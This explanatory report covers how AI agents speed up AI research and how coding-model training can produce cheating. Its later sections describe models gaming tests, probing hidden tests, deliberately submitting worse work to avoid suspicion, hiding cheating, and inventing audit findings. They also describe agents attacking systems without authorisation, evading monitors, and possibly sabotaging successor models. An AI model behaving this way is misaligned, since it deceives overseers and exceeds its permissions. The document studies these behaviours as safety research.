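Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. METR estimated that ten developers in its early 2025 trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by more than a factor of about two. AI already wrote most of the company's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the models behind the later rise don't seem much wordier.

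Much of the extra code may also be worth less than the code people used to write. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Similarly, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than software releases.

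### Work done by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company calls this measure its R&D Automation Index.

The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Suppose people lead 100 tasks, and a company then adds 35 less important ones that agents lead. AI now leads 26 percent of the tasks, but people are doing as much as before. If agents instead took over 26 percent of the existing work and did it instantly, the whole would get done about 1.35 times faster, according to Amdahl's law. The same index value could therefore mean that AI saves people no time or a substantial amount, and it leaves out any help Claude gives on work that people still lead.

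*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projects the index forward from Anthropic's data. In his projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and near-full automation plausibly follows by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. But the companies probably handed over the easiest work first, and agents' poor results at inventing training methods suggest that some of the rest is much harder.

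*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026 the ratio was still below one, so it more than tripled over the summer. Use is very uneven. By mid-August the top tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 worth of agent computing a day, while the median researcher used just over $600.

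But a day of an agent's work is not worth a day of a researcher's. An agent can spend hours on an approach a person would drop after ten minutes, and a researcher running four agents at once may use only the best result. Because the ratio measures effort, it would go up if agents took longer to do the same work.

OpenAI published these figures when it announced that it had met its September 2026 goal of an automated research intern. Its definition of the intern does not require it to succeed most of the time. A month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents were finishing only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. A person with that record would not be considered reliable, but an automated intern that costs little and can attempt many tasks at once may still be very useful.

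OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This is a more direct measure of research than hours or spending, but by then researchers had more computing power as well as better agents, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two causes.

### Output per researcher

The usual way to measure output is to ask people. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the low-priority work that inflates the code figures. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

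People have badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each one. They took about 20 percent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is now out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

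METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the trial's data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably gained the most from it, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not properly time developers who ran several agents at once.

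A later survey, METR (2026), again relied on people's own estimates. Respondents estimated that their work in March 2026 was worth twice what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. In its May 2026 review, METR said an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had little value as evidence about risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and other problems.

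The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether people with more practice and better tools make the same error, but an estimate based on code rather than self-reports is close to 2.7.

### From eight times the code to two and a half times the output

Kwa asks how much more research Anthropic's staff must be doing if they produce eight times as much code. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that a researcher's output is

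code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa takes this to be half, roughly the median answer from people asked for a reasonable figure. If code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of two, because half the work has not become any faster. That limit assumes that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, so they could use at most twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, Kwa concludes that they have changed how they work.

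The estimated speedup depends surprisingly little on how easily code can replace other work. The table shows Kwa's calculation for three values of the elasticity of substitution (higher values mean easier replacement).

| Elasticity | How much faster an hour of coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
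| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the first case, researchers shift most of their time from coding to other research, so only an enormous speed-up could explain the rise in code. In the last case, they spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up could explain it.

A simple calculation gives a speedup of 2.8 times, which Kwa lowers to about 2.5 to allow for agents helping less with the most important code. This could still be too high. The estimate falls to around two if AI code is 1.8 times as wordy as human code, and further if researchers build things because building them has become fun. It could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the simple calculation would give 3.2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

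### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A rise in researchers' output does not necessarily speed up model improvement by the same amount, because research also depends on computing power. The best evidence on model improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's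 internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. METR divided the number of points Anthropic's models had gained per year since October 2025 by the earlier rate.

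| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment judged a doubling likely.

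AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That claim is broader than what METR measured. AECI covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far AECI scores reflect real-world ability. Models also already get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further improvement hard to measure.

The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. It was less of a surprise inside Anthropic. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below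 two and said it was plausible that it had already passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The number matters because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

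METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. If the pace of research has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old rate, the low figure, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times. METR thinks other causes played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

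METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. But companies also use computing power for experiments, so Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the acceleration. The two estimates are hard to compare because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its estimate.

A change of this size has also happened before with little help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies started to focus on reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People had found a better way to train models. Coding agents can't have caused the speedup, since Claude still wrote almost none of Anthropic's code at the time.

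This precedent weakens any argument that AI must have caused a doubling. It also makes METR's result more impressive. Nearly all of METR's comparison period falls after April 2024, so if Anthropic followed the public trend, its models have doubled a pace that was already fast.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came from people working with agents. This fits the argument that research can speed up a lot while people still choose its direction. It is also evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that agents will hardly affect the pace of research until they have research taste.

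### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to take them largely on trust because some of the evidence is redacted. Mowshowitz believes the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the benchmark scores. He may be right, since METR could have said that its conclusions went too far and did not. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

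METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capability and safety, so no outside party has confirmed its estimate that safety gets about 6 percent.

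The redactions matter most for predictions. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. Sceptics would most want to examine this finding because their case depends on bottlenecks.

### Why public trend lines can look flatter

Someone who looks only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress has not sped up much. Mowshowitz accepts that the public scores fit a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Such a jump is hard to tell apart from a lasting acceleration at first. Suppose an index normally rises 12 points a year, and one exceptional model adds 12 extra points at once. After a year the index has risen 24 points, apparently double the normal pace. If nothing else changes, it will have risen 36 points after two years, or one and a half times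 the normal pace, and the apparent acceleration will keep fading.

Unreleased models help settle the matter because they show what happened after the jump. Mowshowitz thinks the single-jump account no longer fits when several of them are included. Including them also raises the estimate from the roughly 1.7 times that Anthropic gave with an earlier model to METR's 1.9 times.

A growing delay before release would also hide some progress from the public. Suppose a company's models improve at twice the old rate, but over one year the delay between internal use and public release grows from two months to five. The public would see only nine months of progress that year, so the pace would appear to be 1.5 times the old rate.

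But 1.7 is already much higher than 1.4, the figure METR got for models from all developers, so secrecy can't explain the whole difference. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading instead. Anthropic may also have sped up more than the rest of the industry.

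The indexes also use different tests. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and shares few results with Epoch's public data, so the two scores are not directly comparable. If Anthropic tests more of the skills it trains hardest, such as coding, its index will rise faster than a more general one, even if both are accurate.

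Public scores are too imprecise to show clearly a recent change in the pace of AI progress. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, a rise of about 17 points a year. But the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro's score spans almost 7 points, or about five months of progress at that rate. Scores from a few models released over half a year can't reliably show whether the pace has doubled.

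Analysts must also choose what shape of trend to fit. Epoch AI has compared a straight line, two lines joined at a break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that get steeper. These can fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. With two joined lines, the pace changes once and then stays constant, while an exponential curve keeps getting steeper. METR's doubling is compatible with either, so it isn't enough to show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

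### What a doubled pace requires of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of model improvement, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If that computing power grows no faster than before, any speed-up in overall progress must come from algorithms. To double the rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of it, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

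Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips does not change, a two- to threefold gain in algorithms requires the square of that gain in labour, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a still larger gain to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

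The match is less convincing than it looks because each step in Cotra's calculation involves a guess, and staff estimates are the kind of evidence that METR's 2025 trial gave reason to doubt. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times also leads to a different answer. By the same reasoning, it would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and models only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The figure for models is at the low end of METR's range.

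Kwa's figure is for the spring and METR's is for October, when Anthropic had better models, so both could be right if researchers' output rose steeply over the summer. Otherwise, either the pace of improvement has not doubled or something besides AI caused more of the increase than METR thinks. Anthropic could help determine which is true by estimating how much useful work its researchers did in each quarter, discounting wordy or unnecessary code.

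Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But the same argument about easy ideas running out implies that agents have to keep making researchers more productive just to hold the pace at twice the old rate, and by a growing margin for the pace to increase again. If the next few models help researchers only slightly more than the current ones do, progress will slow even though agents are doing more of the work than ever.

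## Does training for coding teach models to cheat or sabotage?

A company gains little from agents that do research quickly if it can't trust their results. Training for coding can undermine that trust because it rewards a model for passing tests, and a model can sometimes pass a test without doing the work. There is good evidence that models learn to cheat this way, and some evidence that they come to care about whatever is scoring them. The evidence that they deliberately sabotage their developers' work is much weaker, though sabotage would also be much harder to detect.

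### How a test can reward cheating

Suppose a model has to fix a function that should return the median of a list of numbers. The function takes the middle number without first sorting the list, so for 3, 1, 2 it returns 1 instead of 2. A test that checks for the right answer therefore fails.

The model can fix the function by adding a line that sorts the list. It can also change the expected answer in the test file to 1, or leave the bug alone and add a line that returns 2 whenever the list is 3, 1, 2. The reward program checks only whether the test passes, so all three attempts earn the full reward of 1.

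Now suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a harder bug. Two attempts fix it, 14 pass by cheating and 48 fail. Training reinforces all 16 passing attempts equally, and because most of them cheated, the model will probably cheat more often on the next hard bug. On an easy bug, nearly every passing attempt would be honest. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks a model can only occasionally solve, which are also the most useful for training.

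Developers can lock the test file and check the function on lists hidden from the model. These precautions block both tricks, but they also create an incentive to find out what the hidden tests contain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

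Another precaution is to have a second program look for cheating and take away the reward when it finds any. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In the example, a monitor that caught 12 of the 14 cheating attempts would leave two honest fixes and two undetected cheats, so half of the reward would go to undetected cheating.

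Hu and colleagues tried a different approach. When a monitor detects cheating, their method stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. Deleting them prevented some cheating that the monitor had never detected, and the model still learned the intended task. But they tested this only with small models and simple monitors.

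### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and sabotage

Editing the median test is reward hacking, whatever the reason for it. A model might do it out of habit, because similar edits earned rewards before, without representing the idea of a reward at all. Reward-seeking is a more general aim, in which the model works out what its grader wants and acts on that. (A grader is any program or person that scores the model's work.)

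A reward-seeker doesn't always cheat. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes a model that could hard-code the answers to some tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as its developers intended, but only while it expects cheating to be caught. Meinke attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to reward-seeking, arguing that training had surely never rewarded the agents for breaking into another company.

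Sabotage is deliberate, hidden damage to the work a model has been given. A cheating model might fake a passing test to make the task look finished, while a saboteur might write a safety test meant to miss a certain fault. The distinction is not always clear. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model cheated for a score, but it also hid the cheating, as a saboteur would have to.

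### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

If a model learns only to edit test files, better tests will solve most of the problem, but the problem is much more serious if learning to cheat at coding makes the model less trustworthy elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that it does. Models trained on open reward hacking behaved worse in situations unlike those they had trained on. Hu and colleagues say hacking could spread to other behaviours, including deception and the sabotage of research.

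Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. It can then apply that lesson in situations unrelated to tests.

This explanation suggests a simple remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developers tell the model that the shortcut is acceptable, for example by saying that it only has to make the median test pass. A model that edits the test is then doing what it was told, so the reward doesn't also teach it to defy its developers. According to Højmark and colleagues, inoculation prompting partly prevents the wider misbehaviour but can still leave unwanted effects. It also doesn't make the shortcut less rewarding, so a company that wants honest bug fixes still needs tests that only honest fixes can pass.

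Anthropic studied the question again in August 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, as before, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Hu and colleagues cite the August study as a sign that hacking could lead models to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

These experiments show that cheating can spread, but not how much it has spread in the models companies sell, which go through other training meant to make them honest.

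### How o3 changed during training

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and an honest model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader.

The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed only at improving its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation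 marks, so neither was more correct.

Reward-seeking is measured by how differently the two copies behave. If the first copy uses single quotes 70 percent of the time when the grader supposedly prefers them, and the second uses them 30 percent of the time when users supposedly do, the gap is 40 points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed only users' preferences would show a gap in the other direction.

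The researchers repeated this with three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late versions of the model. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes.

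Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
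|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more dishonest than the early one when dishonesty appeared likely to score well, and more honest when honesty did. More training had made its honesty depend on the grader. A company with an excellent grader might see only the good behaviour and be surprised by what the model did when nobody appeared to be scoring it. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

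To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for an ordinary open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Training models to cheat seems to make them more responsive to their graders, though by very different amounts.

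In the o3 results, the rise was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. They also tested different versions of o3 from the one OpenAI released. Safety training might have removed the tendency, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it reliably would, because a reward-seeker can respond by learning what scores well with safety graders.

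The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result counts against Meinke's claim that models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently. Meinke also worked on the o3 study, so that claim does not independently support the study's findings.

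### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread during training even if nobody means to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts have some trait, such as speculating about the grader. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of *r*₁ and the others earn *r*₀. In a simple version, where attempts become more common in proportion to their reward, the share with the trait changes at a rate proportional to

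*p* (1 − *p*) (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

The trait spreads whenever *r*₁ is higher than *r*₀, even if it doesn't cause the higher reward. For example, a model might speculate about its grader mostly when it is also checking its work carefully. The careful checking raises the reward, and the speculation spreads along with it. In one experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers made an unrelated trait more common among good actions. The trait rose or fell almost exactly as the equation predicted.

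The equation also suggests that developers could easily miss such a trait at first. If the difference in reward stays the same, a trait spreads about 25 times as fast when half of all attempts have it as when 1 percent do.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

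Suppose a company runs 100,000 training attempts. If it spreads them over ten coding environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts in each, which is plenty to discover a trick that works only there. With 1,000 environments, it gets 100 attempts in each and is much less likely to learn a separate trick for every one. But the model can practice a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks and providing it, in all 100,000 attempts, however the company divides them.

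*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a toy model. With enough variety in the training, reward-seeking became dominant even when it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took.

But doing the task properly is also a general strategy. In the example of computing a median, an honest model and a reward-seeker both write the line that sorts the list if the hidden tests are good enough. Varied environments favour both over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking beats honesty only in environments where cheating scores better. If that is true of 2 percent of environments, those consistently favour the reward-seeker and the rest favour neither.

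Better tests would reduce that advantage, but they might not remove reward-seeking that a model had already learned. On a perfect test, a reward-seeking model earns the same reward as an honest one, so training does not favor honesty over reward-seeking.

### How often current models cheat

Evaluators find very different rates of cheating depending on the task. The AI security company Gray Swan published new figures in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

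OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cheating rates were much higher on some tests of hacking skill earlier in the year. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding the passes that involved cheating, the pass rate was 26.1 percent.

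Kouremetis also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating. The strictest wording, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. In the same month, the AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not acknowledge it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

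Cheating can also inflate measurements of how capable agents are. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report which found that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. A model that appears to complete half of such tasks may legitimately complete 42 percent or fewer, and its true time horizon is shorter than reported.

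*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the December figures mean OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly solved the problem. On a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

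A low score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added sentence, so some of the improvement may be real.

On a broader set of tests peralice helped run, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although Gray Swan had given the two models the same score. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss. The numbers it gave when describing its solutions differed slightly from the ones in its code, and peralice at first assumed the program flagging these attempts was wrong.

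### Sabotage by a model that helps build its successor

When an agent cheats while working on a customer's billing software, the damage is usually limited to that software, but an agent that works on the next AI model can affect everything the new model does. For example, the cheating agent might be writing tests to train its successor. If the successor can pass those tests by hard-coding the answers, it will learn to cheat too, even though the agent was only trying to finish its own task.

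A model that intended harm could do much more with the same access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, treats this danger as already relevant to AI companies. A model used widely inside a company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about whether they are safe. Screening the training data is not a complete defence, because some harmful data can get through. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

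Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports on its models' abilities, their tendency to misbehave, how the company monitors them and the overall level of risk. It recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do serious damage unnoticed, that it shows no inclination to try, or that the company limits its access and checks its work closely enough to catch any attempt.

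Anthropic says that an early case may rely heavily on the limits of a model's abilities. This argument is the most convincing one while those limits last, because it holds even if the model has bad intentions. But the limits are disappearing. In February 2026, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, got near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than people (*Scheming research*). The tests measured what the model could do when asked, so they don't show that it would sabotage anything by choice.

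The results on models' inclination to sabotage are more reassuring. Apollo reported low rates of sabotage and hidden deception for a later OpenAI model, comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex. But models' awareness of testing weakens this kind of evidence most, since a low rate of sabotage could mean either that a model is not inclined to do harm or that it expects to be watched. OpenAI found that, by the end of training for capabilities, models' reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

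Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models hard-code test answers and play down problems in order to score well, though their motives are still somewhat inconsistent. Redwood considers this a serious danger, even though a model that wants approval and has no plan of its own might seem safer than a saboteur. Increasingly coherent motives of this kind, in Redwood's view, might eventually lead people to lose control.

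A more immediate problem for safety research is that training can make auditing models unreliable. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Claude model to look for hidden bad behaviour in other models. Under the first scoring methods they tried, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. As far as anyone knows, it was not trying to sabotage the audit, but a company relying on it would have been badly misinformed.

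Rosu and Wang largely fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations instead of scoring each one separately, and by including harmless models in the training so that false alarms would lower the auditor's reward. The small auditor then matched a much larger Claude model without raising many false alarms. Rosu and Wang could do this because they had planted the bad behaviour themselves and knew the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for a new model that may have faults no one has thought of.

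### How competition affects cheating

Competition gives companies a reason to build as many coding environments as they can, but having more environments does not by itself increase the proportion of training that rewards cheating. If 2 percent of environments have flawed tests, a company spends about 2 percent of its training on them whether it has 1,000 environments or 10,000. The proportion rises if the company builds environments faster than it can check them. A race to release models makes this more likely, especially if AI writes the tests and another AI checks them. The greater variety of environments could also favour reward-seeking, if van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is right.

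On the other hand, an agent that fakes results is a bad product. A programmer who merges the fake median fix will discover the bug when a customer enters a different list, and may switch to a rival's agent. The Gray Swan results fit this argument, since the two leading sellers of coding agents have the models that cheat least. According to InternetUA, Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models, which would make AI companies lose more sales when their models cheat.

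However, the results don't prove that customers caused the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ many safety researchers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of faster and cheaper models, so comparing it with the other two companies' best models isn't fair. METR had also earlier detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, even though OpenAI was already competing hard for coding customers.

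Customers can also punish only the cheating they notice. If they judge agents by whether the tests pass, they can end up rewarding cheating, as a flawed reward program does, and an agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug may lose business to one that hides its failure. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to work better against obvious faults, such as deleted files, than against a report that slightly misstates what the code does.

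The incentive to catch cheating is weakest for models that a company keeps for its own research, where a researcher under pressure to beat a rival may accept a good result without checking it closely. The company still has a reason to want honest agents, because false results waste computing power and misdirect its research. But it has more reason to catch an agent that exaggerates how well a training method works than one that exaggerates how well a safety test works. The training method will disappoint as soon as someone uses it at scale, while the safety test may seem to work until the model meets a situation the test left out.

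## What happens when coding agents get broad access to computer systems

An agent that cheats can do far more damage if it can reach the internet, log in to other machines and start more agents than if it can only edit one folder. In 2026, agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real computer systems that nobody had asked them to access. Most of the known attacks happened during security tests, so generalizing from them to agents that write software for customers requires care.

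### Why useful agents need broad permissions

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's billing records to a new database. The agent needs a shell, the text interface for running commands, to start the billing program and its tests. It needs network access to download software packages and read documentation. It also needs credentials, such as passwords or access keys, to log in to both databases. It will finish a large job sooner if it can start other agents and divide the work among them.

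These permissions nearly always allow more than the task requires. A shell that can run tests can also delete files, and a key that lets the agent copy records from the old database may also let it erase them. Developers can grant narrower permissions, but then they have to predict everything the agent will need.

They can also make the agent ask for approval first, which is slow. If the billing job takes 200 tool calls, 40 of them need approval, and the developer takes 90 seconds on average to notice and answer each request, the agent spends an hour waiting. A developer running ten such agents faces 400 requests and will probably stop reading them carefully after approving the first few dozen harmless ones, so heavy use of agents makes approval both more time-consuming and less protective.

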